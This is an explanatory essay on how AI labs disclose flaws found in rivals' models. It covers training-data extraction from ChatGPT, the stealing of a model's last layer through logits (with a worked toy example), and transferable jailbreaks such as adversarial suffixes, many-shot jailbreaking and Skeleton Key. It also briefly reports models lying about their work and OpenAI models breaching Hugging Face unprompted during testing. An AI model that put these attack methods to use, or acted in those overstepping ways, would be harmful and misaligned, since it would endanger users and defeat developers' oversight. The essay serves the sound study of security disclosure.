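# What an AI lab should do when it finds a flaw in a rival's model

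## What counts as a flaw, and how software makers learned to report them

Companies that build AI models also test their competitors' models, partly to compare products and partly to learn whether an attack that works on one system works on another. Sometimes the testers find a flaw, meaning a repeatable behaviour of a model or AI product that its developer or its users would want fixed. The company then has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and what to publish. Software makers have faced the same decision about one another's programs for decades, and their usual practice is now coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. AI companies have inherited this practice, although it only partly fits their products.

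Suppose researchers at one lab have a prompt that gets a rival's chatbot to give detailed help with a weapon, and it works most of the time. A rival here is any company that competes in AI models or products, even one that is also an investor, supplier or customer. If the researchers tell only the developer, its engineers can work on a fix before attackers hear of the problem. Meanwhile, the public keeps trusting safeguards that don't work, and other companies whose models share the weakness don't know about it. Telling those companies or a government as well protects more people but also makes a leak more likely. Publishing immediately warns everyone, including attackers. Staying silent requires nothing of the finder but leaves the public exposed to whoever discovers the same prompt next.

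### Four kinds of flaw

The standard term in software security is "vulnerability". *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines it as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has relayed vulnerability reports since 1988. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI, keeps most of that wording in its definition of "flaw" but extends the policy to cover safety and other undesirable effects. A flaw needs no malicious intent and need not have hurt anyone yet. The idea of broadening software disclosure in this way goes back at least to *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), which proposed a "coordinated flaw disclosure" process for machine learning. "Flaw" is the more useful term here because much of what labs find in each other's models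 would not qualify as a security vulnerability.

These flaws fall into four broad kinds: jailbreaks and prompt injections, which steer a model through the text it reads; leaks of private data or trade secrets; backdoors, which stay hidden until a trigger appears; and deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour. How to disclose a flaw depends on who can do harm with it and whether anyone can fix it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker is the user, who can be anyone with an account. The worst are universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks to AI companies, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers can usually block a particular jailbreak once they know about it.

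Prompt injection belongs with jailbreaks because it steers a model by the same route, but here the user is the victim. An outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a job applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C explains for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre why this problem may never be completely fixed. SQL injection is an old attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it completely by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. The practical remedy is to limit what the system is allowed to do after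 it reads material from an outsider.

Another kind of flaw is a leak, in which a model's output gives away text from its training data or information about its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone able to send the right queries can exploit a leak, which harms either the person whose data comes out or the developer whose trade secrets do. The developer of a hosted model can stop the leak, but nobody can take back what others have already copied.

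A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, typically because someone tampered with the model or its training data. Anyone who knows the trigger can use it, and other users may set it off by accident. Backdoors are hardest to deal with in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, because the developer can't recall or update the copies. For these models, deployers (the companies that build on, host or resell the model) are best placed to act, but a private message to the developer doesn't reach them.

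Deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour can occur without an attacker. A model might lie to its user about work it has done, or take a harmful action nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Developers usually try to fix such behaviour with further training, then test again to see whether it has gone. A description of the behaviour helps a criminal much less than a working jailbreak does, so there is less reason to keep it secret while the developer works on a fix. Users also have more to gain from hearing about it early.

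### From secrecy to coordination

*Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, a 2007 essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, gives a partisan but clear history of how researchers came to publish software flaws. At first they sent the details of a flaw to the company that made the program. Companies ignored them, and some threatened to sue if they went public. Researchers then tried announcing that a flaw existed without giving details, but companies dismissed such flaws as "theoretical" until an attacker exploited one, and then patched it very quickly. By Schneier's account, companies began to fix flaws only once researchers published everything. A company has little economic reason to fix a flaw that hurts its customers much more than itself, so it treats the flaw as a public-relations problem, and publication makes that problem worse.

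Microsoft objected to full disclosure. Scott Culp, who managed its security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy", as Schneier (2001) reported in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. Under the compromise, "responsible disclosure", the researcher reported a flaw privately and published later, which gave the company time to fix it before the flaw became public. Schneier accepted this compromise, but he thought it worked only as long as the researcher really might publish everything.

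Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced the word "responsible" with "coordinated" but barely changed the substance. The company hoped to get past an argument it called endless. Under the policy, the finder reports the flaw to the vendor, or to a coordinator who will pass the report on, and withholds the details until the vendor has had a chance to offer a tested fix. If attacks are already under way, the finder and vendor may publish earlier, with advice on protection.

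The practice has a settled order of steps, which CERT/CC's guide lays out with slightly different names:

1. **Report.** The finder tells the developer what the fault is, which versions have it and how to make it happen.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The developer confirms that the report has arrived and that somebody is handling it.
3. **Reproduction.** The developer's engineers try to trigger the fault themselves, since some reports are wrong or describe something already known, and rank it against their other work.
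4. **Fix.** They write and test a patch, or failing that a workaround.
5. **Advisory.** The developer, the finder or both publish a notice of the danger and the remedy. Whoever runs the software still has to install the patch.
6. **Credit.** The advisory names the finder, which costs the developer little and gives the next finder a reason to report privately.

The time between the first step and the fifth is the embargo. Some finders set its length in advance, and others leave it open. Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, allows 90 days. CERT/CC sums up the process as two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what to do about what they know, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?"

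Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) claims that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported security flaws before a fix is released, and that the record is far worse for flaws published before a fix. The post gives no figures, and Microsoft is an interested party. The comparison is also not quite fair, since people are more likely to publish early when attacks have already begun. Still, it is plausible that private reporting leads to fewer attacks, and this is compatible with Schneier's point about pressure. A private report protects people during the embargo, and the prospect of publication gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw in that time.

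### What changes when the product is a model

Flaws in language models are harder to reproduce than ordinary bugs. An ordinary bug usually appears whenever the same version of a program gets the same input. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that works now may fail a minute later, and a developer who tries it once and sees a refusal has not refuted the report. The measured success rate also depends on how the answers are graded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that put the same harmful requests to a model repeatedly, without changing a word. The success rate was 100% when the check only looked for phrases of refusal, 50% when another model graded the answers, and roughly 42% on an informal reading by hand. A finder who quotes a success rate without saying how the answers were graded has therefore not established very much.

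An automated judge can be as erratic as the model it grades. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four known attack methods against five open-weight models and counted a jailbreak as successful only if an automated judge classified the result as harmful on every one of several checks. Going from one check to ten lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they switched off the judge's randomness, so the instability in this part of the experiment came from the grading.

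OpenAI's safety bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, requires a behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. That threshold is a sensible way to filter out unreliable reports, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can keep trying. If a jailbreak works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give about an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), provided the developer doesn't notice and close the account first.

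Fixes for models are also less definite than fixes for ordinary software. A programmer repairs a bug by changing the code at fault and can often show why the old attack no longer works. A model has no faulty line to change, so its developer retrains it or puts a filter in front of it, then tests whether the attack still gets through. Those tests can't cover every rewording. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, warned in *Securing AI* that patches for machine-learning systems often close a hole only partly and can be expensive or reduce performance. It concluded that disclosures should inform users as well as vendors, which is still good advice. Its finding that attacks on these systems are brittle and serve mostly as warnings is now outdated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals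 have used jailbreaks in their work.

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They and Google can both be partly right. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, but a developer can still block a particular one within a reasonable time. The second fact matters more for coordinated disclosure, since the embargo exists to deal with one reported problem. Publishing the details of a software flaw is fairly safe for anyone who has installed the patch, but an embargo on a jailbreak can't provide the same assurance.

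Attacks found on one model tend to work on others, a problem known as transfer. Software has a similar problem when many products share a component, but the finder can at least look up who uses the component. With models, the only way to know is to try the attack on each one. Longpre and colleagues found that developers who receive a report don't pass it on by default, so the finder must write to each affected company separately. A leak becomes more likely with every party added and the longer the embargo runs. A company that quickly fixes its model and announces the fix may expose slower ones. The finder's own employer may also be one of the affected companies.

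Researchers haven't settled which findings call for a report. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes successful jailbreaks but keeps the exact prompts private. None of the three companies was notified before publication, on the ground that the techniques were general framings already in the literature. The reasoning has some force, since a developer learns little from hearing that role-play sometimes works, but a developer could test against and train on the particular prompts that worked. In software security, new instances of known attacks still call for a report. SQL injection has been public knowledge for nearly thirty years, and a tester who finds a new case of it on a bank's website is expected to tell the bank.

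### What rivalry adds

A competitor has motives that a university researcher doesn't, and the oldest complaint is that it enjoys embarrassing its rival. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, after Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft conceded that Google had kept to its announced timetable but said the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". When Google's Project Zero team exposed another unpatched Microsoft flaw two years later, Schneier (2017), in *Google Discloses Details of an Unpatched Microsoft Vulnerability*, supported the deadline but wondered what competitive pressure the team was under. Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) says more bluntly that Google is not neutral, because it gains when confidence in competitors' products falls. A reader replied beneath the post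 that half the vulnerabilities then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products, which, if true, is a better defence than any statement of good intentions.

Rivalry can also keep a company quiet. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models firms that must decide whether to share what they know about attacks and defences. In its simplest example, each firm gains an amount *G* from every other firm that shares, and loses an amount *L* if it shares. That loss can include customers it would have won if attackers had hit a competitor. Take five firms, with *G* = 1 and *L* = 2. If all of them share, each ends up with 4 − 2 = 2. A firm that keeps quiet while the other four share gets 4. Each firm does better by keeping quiet whatever the others do, but if all five keep quiet, each gets nothing. Repeated dealings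 can sustain cooperation, provided the firms have some way, even an imperfect one, of judging who has been honest.

Those firms are sharing their own security information, not reporting holes in somebody else's product. *Strategic Discovery and Sharing of Vulnerabilities in Competitive Environments* (Khouzani, Pham and Cid, 2014) models a closer case, in which competitors build on a common platform and a bug that one of them finds affects the rest. AI labs are in roughly that position when a jailbreak transfers between their models. The paper proposes a mediator who collects the bugs from each firm and manages the sharing so that none loses its competitive advantage.

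A lab may also want to keep a flaw to itself because it is learning from it. The lab can try a jailbreak of a rival's model on its own safeguards, and a leak may reveal how the rival built its product. Competitors can also learn from a public warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a lab that publishes evidence of danger in its own model, which shows competitors what is achievable and may lead one of them to speed up its research. The paper's example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The paper covers a lab's disclosures about itself, so it applies to reports about rivals only by analogy, but a report detailing what a jailbroken model can do would give competitors some of the same information.

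The developer who receives the report can guess at all of these motives. CERT/CC advises companies to presume that anyone who reports a problem means well, but that is easier to presume of a student than of a competitor about to launch a product. The developer may suspect that the rival has exaggerated the severity, or is asking about the fix to learn how the safeguards work. The developer isn't neutral either. Labs like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and this gives them a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor.

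### A policy for other companies' software

One way to contain such motives is to write the rules before a case arises. Microsoft did this in 2011, announcing in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure From Philosophy to Practice* an internal policy for employees who find vulnerabilities in other companies' products. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Updates Vulnerability Disclosure Policies*, Microsoft's first public advisories under the new approach concerned bugs in Chrome and Opera, two competitors of its own browser, and the browsers' makers had already patched them.

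OpenAI followed in June 2025, reporting in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its AI systems had begun to find unknown vulnerabilities in other people's software and that it expected many more. Under the September version of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each finding before it goes out, and a second engineer does so if the first one made the discovery. OpenAI then reports the finding privately, normally through the vendor's own channel, and checks whether it uses the affected product itself. It doesn't commit to a fixed timeline. It usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if, for example, attacks are under way, the vendor doesn't respond or act diligently, or the public interest requires it.

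The policy covers open-source and commercial software that OpenAI examines through code review, and problems it comes across while using "third-party software and systems". It doesn't mention the behaviour of other companies' models. Its examples of impact are denial of service and memory corruption, and reports are supposed to identify affected versions or ranges of code changes. None of that fits a jailbreak or a model that deceives its user, even if "systems" could be stretched to cover a competitor's chatbot. OpenAI accepts reports of such problems in its own products through its *Safety Bug Bounty*, which covers safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The outbound policy has no equivalent, so an OpenAI researcher who finds the same kind of problem in a rival's model has no published rule to follow.

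## Google DeepMind researchers and OpenAI's models, 2023–2024

Before OpenAI wrote its outbound policy, it received two reports of flaws in its models from teams led by Google DeepMind staff. In August 2023, one team told OpenAI that a simple prompt made ChatGPT recite its training data. That December, an overlapping team reported that OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' programs query its models, revealed part of the models themselves. Each time, the researchers delayed publication for about 90 days, a period they borrowed from software security. These are the clearest early cases of one lab's staff reporting a flaw in another lab's model, and apparently the first use of a 90-day embargo between AI labs.

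### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from and can repeat it word for word. Developers train a chatbot further so that it behaves like an assistant, and this extra training seemed to have stopped ChatGPT from repeating memorised text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed that the memorised text was still there. A repetitive prompt made gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model they tested, stop responding like an assistant and produce what looked like scraps of web pages, some of which were real. Seven of the ten authors listed Google DeepMind as an employer, three of them jointly with a university, and the others worked at Cornell, UC Berkeley and ETH Zurich.

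The team couldn't see OpenAI's training set, so it gathered nine terabytes of public web text to compare with ChatGPT's output. It counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row matched exactly. This was a strict test, since the researchers found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, in news articles written after the web text was collected.

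With $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised, such as phone numbers and email addresses. If anything, these counts are low, because a manual web search on 494 outputs found 150 copied passages where the automatic comparison had found 70. The paper's larger estimate, that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte, is much less certain because it assumes that ChatGPT memorises text in the same way as a different, open model.

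According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. The researchers did not find that the output matched public web text until 31 July. In early August, several other people stumbled on the same trick and posted it online without realising what the text was. The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The prompt was therefore public throughout the embargo, and the researchers were keeping only its significance secret.

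They also sent drafts to the makers of LLaMA, Falcon, Mistral and the other open models in the study, who could at least use the warning when training their next models.

OpenAI worked with the team on a fix, and the team thanked it in the paper. ChatGPT refused the prompt when a reporter tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But a reporter for The Decoder could still trigger the behaviour in a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A model that runs only on company servers can still have more than one host, and a fix at one may not reach the others.

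The researchers printed the prompt and the 100 longest passages in the paper. They thought this was safe after 90 days, and they wanted to warn developers against using language models on private data without extreme safeguards. In the paper they call ChatGPT "the least private model we have studied", and in the blog post they write "It's wild to us that our attack works". Such blunt remarks from a competitor's employees invite the suspicion that Microsoft voiced about Google in 2015. But the paper includes the methods and counts, so a sceptical reader can judge the evidence without trusting the researchers' motives.

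### How output scores revealed a model's size

The December report concerned the model's own parameters. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer could use ordinary queries to work out the size of a model's last layer and a version of the layer itself. Most of the team again worked at Google DeepMind, with others at ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and McGill. Another co-author, Eric Wallace, had contributed to the ChatGPT paper while at UC Berkeley and now worked at OpenAI.

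To choose its next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, typically a few thousand entries long. It then multiplies that vector by a matrix, *W*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary (about 100,000 for GPT-4). This gives each token a score, called a logit. OpenAI kept *W* secret, and for its newer models also the length of the hidden vector, or the model's "width", which is a rough guide to the size of the whole model.

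The leak exists because the list of scores is so much longer than the hidden vector behind it. Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of length two, and suppose that three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). To get a token's score, multiply its row of *W* by the hidden vector, entry by entry, and add up:

| Token | Row of *W* | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
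|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| bird | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider sees only the three columns of scores. The column for prompt 3 is twice the column for prompt 2 minus the column for prompt 1 (for "bird", 2 × 5 − 0 = 10). Any further column would also be a combination of the first two, because the model builds every column of scores from the same two columns of *W*. The outsider counts two independent columns of scores and correctly concludes that the hidden vector has length two.

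If the scores from *n* prompts form the columns of a matrix *Q*, then *Q* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors, each of length *h*. The rank of *Q*, meaning its number of independent columns, can't exceed *h*. It equals *h* if the prompts are numerous and varied enough and the columns of *W* are independent.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore computed the singular values of *Q*, which measure how far the columns spread in each independent direction, and looked for the point where they suddenly drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For five of the six open models they tried, the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers then found that the model used only 757 of its dimensions.

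The same calculation yields *W* only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible *h* × *h* matrix *G*. Since *WH* = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*H*), *WG* with hidden vectors *G*⁻¹*H* produces exactly the same scores as *W* with *H*. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which of the two the company is using.

No company that the researchers knew of showed its customers all the scores. OpenAI's API reported log-probabilities (a rescaled form of the scores) for the five likeliest tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers push chosen tokens up or down. Together these two features gave away enough to reconstruct the whole list. Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness, and Anthropic's models escaped because Anthropic had never offered logit bias. Carlini and colleagues report these results for five OpenAI models:

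| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

### What OpenAI confirmed, and what it asked to keep secret

The researchers' blog post about this paper, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says they had the idea in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a proof of concept in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and also several popular ones that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked there. Google changed its API after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The first version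 of the paper is dated 11 March.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission in advance to attack the five models, and afterwards confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It also asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers agreed, and they deleted the data they had extracted. They ran the full last-layer extraction only on ada and babbage, two old models, and estimated the cost for the others to avoid endangering their parameters. The code they released contains no proprietary parameters and nothing that can extract weights directly from a known API, according to a copy of its notes on Ecosyste.ms.

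This arrangement was good for the public. Readers lost two numbers of little use to them and gained OpenAI's confirmation that the attack worked, which is better evidence than the numbers would have been. It was more awkward for OpenAI, because a group of Google employees could still remember the width of a competitor's flagship model after the files were deleted. PaLM-2 had the same weakness, but no Google model appears in the results because only OpenAI's models had received advance permission. The company that cooperated most is therefore the one whose figures were published, and other companies might wrongly conclude that they are better off not cooperating.

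Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, found the same weakness independently and reported it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They queried gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February, during the embargo, and published in March. They measured the model's width at no more than 4,600 to 4,650, but guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because model widths are usually powers of two and corrupted responses would have inflated the measurement. OpenAI hasn't said whether they were right.

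Finlayson and colleagues also doubted that this was a flaw. Because every model has its own *W*, customers can use the pattern in the scores to check whether a provider has silently changed its model or is reselling somebody else's. They concluded that providers had no need to change their APIs. This is a reasonable point, and closing the leak completely would also have hurt customers who use logit bias for legitimate purposes, such as blocking unwanted words. Google and OpenAI chose a milder fix, restricting queries that used logit bias and log-probabilities together, which made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out.

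The independent discovery helped the case for publishing. "This vulnerability exists whether or not we report on it," Carlini and colleagues wrote, adding that malicious actors would probably find such a simple attack too. People can say this about almost any flaw, and whether it justifies publishing attacks in general is disputed. Here, though, another group had found the flaw during the embargo, as other people had found the ChatGPT prompt the summer before. Both companies had also changed their APIs before the paper came out.

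### Why the two reports went smoothly

Both findings were hard to dispute, which helped. A model's width is a whole number that OpenAI could look up, and a 50-token match with a web page is hard to explain away. A jailbreak's success rate is much easier to dispute. OpenAI could also make both changes on its own servers without persuading millions of customers to install anything, though the Azure copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo is a partial exception.

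The incentives were also unusually good. Unlike the flaws Schneier complained about, the last-layer leak mainly hurt the developer, so OpenAI had a strong reason to act. Google's own product had the same flaw, so its researchers had little reason to gloat. The ChatGPT leak is a harder test because it mainly harmed people whose details were in the training data. OpenAI dealt with that one too, though nobody can say whether it would have done so without an approaching publication date.

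Finally, the two sides knew each other. By December 2023 the Google researchers had already worked with OpenAI on one report through to publication, and one of their co-authors worked there. That probably explains why OpenAI let a competitor's staff attack its live models. A stranger with the same finding couldn't have counted on getting that permission. The published accounts of both cases come mostly from the researchers, who had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, so any friction may have gone unrecorded.

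### Whether the fixes held

The fix protecting the last layer has worked fairly well, though nobody has closed the leak entirely. The researchers estimate that the attack is ten times cheaper when a customer can use logit bias and log-probabilities together. In June 2025, OpenAI's API still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), that was enough to work out other tokens' scores through repeated queries.

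Providers nonetheless now give much less access to log-probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to them, and then only for a handful of models and through workarounds. This may be slightly too strong, since Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, used log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With a single query, they inferred the number format each model uses internally, which is another small trade secret.

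The greater fear in 2024 was that somebody would extend the attack to the rest of the model, but so far this looks unlikely. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues estimated what it would take just to recover the last layer more completely, with most of the scrambling removed. Collecting the data would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 but over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and for a model with 70 billion parameters the computation would take thousands of years on their hardware.

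Recovering parameters deeper in the network is harder still. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model of width 64 and found that 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could reveal them. The width is much harder to hide. Khilar added random noise to the scores, up to about the size of the scores themselves, and the method still returned 64 every time. Researchers were still working on defences in July 2026, when *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposed disturbing the scores specifically to spoil the rank calculation.

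The training-data leak has been harder to fix, as the researchers predicted in 2023. Their blog post distinguished the exploit (one prompt) from the vulnerability (a model that has memorised its training data and can be made to depart from its normal behaviour). OpenAI could easily block the prompt, but the memorised text would stay in the model. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Google DeepMind, later traced the abnormal behaviour in several open models to a mechanism that marks the first token of a text. Long repetition disrupts this mechanism, so the model treats the repeated tokens as if they also came first. The study also found a variant of the attack that would get past a filter looking only for repetition, and a small correction to the model that stops both attacks but does not remove the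 memorised text.

Google's own models turned out to share the weakness. The 2023 paper had said that, to the team's knowledge, the attack worked only on gpt-3.5-turbo. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) cites a later test by Nasr's team on Gemini 1.5 Pro, in which 44% of 3,750 outputs diverged from the expected response, although only 0.35% of the resulting tokens were verbatim training data. The same paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash also diverged, but OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did not. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), Nasr, Rando and colleagues describe two attacks, one of them new since the 2023 paper, and recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models including ChatGPT.

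In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then tried to recover whole books. Cooper had worked on both earlier papers, and the disclosure followed their pattern, except that it involved four companies at once. The researchers wrote to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and said they would publish after 90 days. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

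Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own app, though withdrawing the model didn't fix the flaw. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the embargo ended on 9 December, but the researchers published anyway.

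## Jailbreaks that work on many companies' models, and whether to publish them

Google and OpenAI could each restrict the last-layer leak by changing their own API. A jailbreak that works on many companies' models is harder to deal with, because every developer has to make its own fix and publication exposes whichever is slowest. In three disclosures of such attacks in 2023 and 2024, the finders warned other developers privately and published enough for a capable reader to repeat the attack. They did not say how long they waited between the warning and publication.

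### Three disclosures

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) presented software that searches for text strings that make models less likely to refuse. Three of the six researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University. Two others, Carlini and Nasr, worked at Google DeepMind and helped report the ChatGPT leak to OpenAI a month later.

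The team developed its strings on small open models and then tried them on commercial ones, using 388 harmful requests. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of several strings worked:

| Model | Complied without an attack | Complied with at least one string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

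These figures don't rank the models fairly. PaLM-2 had eight chances to give a harmful answer, while the GPT and Claude models had one. The open models were trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, which Zou and colleagues thought might explain why the attack transferred so well to OpenAI's models. They also suspected a separate filter was protecting Claude, and with some manual work they got harmful output from Claude 2. A finder who sees a 2% success rate on a rival's model therefore can't assume the rival doesn't need to know.

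The second attack, which Anthropic published on 2 April 2024, exploits the very long inputs that newer models accept. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. All five gave harmful answers roughly 100% of the time on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds, because the questionnaire needs only yes or no answers. The tests with harmful requests, such as those about weapons or fraud, used only Claude 2.0.

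The company's announcement, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says the problem was hard to fix. When the model was trained to refuse such prompts, attackers could still succeed with longer ones. Altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one test cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. That test covered only one category of harmful request, and the researchers had not yet measured how the change affected the model's usefulness.

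The third attack, Skeleton Key, uses several messages to get a model to loosen its own rules. Microsoft published it on 26 June 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven affected models: Llama 3 70B, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. It gives no success rates, reporting only that these models "complied fully and without censorship" with test tasks on subjects including explosives and bioweapons. The older GPT-4 resisted the attack in the form most of its users could have tried.

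| | Zou and colleagues | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told beforehand | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | Academics and competing companies, unnamed | The affected vendors |
| Notice given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but under 90 days |
| Released | Paper, code, 1,000 harmful test items | Paper with sample questions and answers | Description, example text, update to a testing tool |
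| Fixes reported | None | Mitigations on Anthropic's own systems | Filters on Azure, changes to Copilot |

Testing began in April, so Microsoft gave other vendors at most 86 days' notice before the full report came out. Before then, Microsoft also mentioned the attack briefly, under another name, in a talk at its Build conference.

None of the three accounts records what the other developers did with the warning. Zou and colleagues predicted that the examples in their paper "will likely cease to function", which is probably right, but anyone could use the released code to look for new ones. They avoided quoting full strings in the body of the paper but included unabridged transcripts in an appendix. That seems inconsistent, although the released code made the omission fairly pointless.

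Anthropic and Microsoft were exposing flaws in products they made or sold. Most of Anthropic's experiments attacked Claude, while Microsoft hosted other companies' models on Azure and had to patch its own Copilot assistants. This makes it hard to accuse either company of merely embarrassing its rivals. But Microsoft had a different commercial interest, because its report recommends the company's own Azure filters as protection. A company that sells the remedy should take particular care to publish success rates.

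Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a routine process by which developers tell each other about significant risks and how to remedy them. Several large developers have since signed an agreement to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing information privately among developers does not settle what to disclose to everyone else.

### The case for publishing

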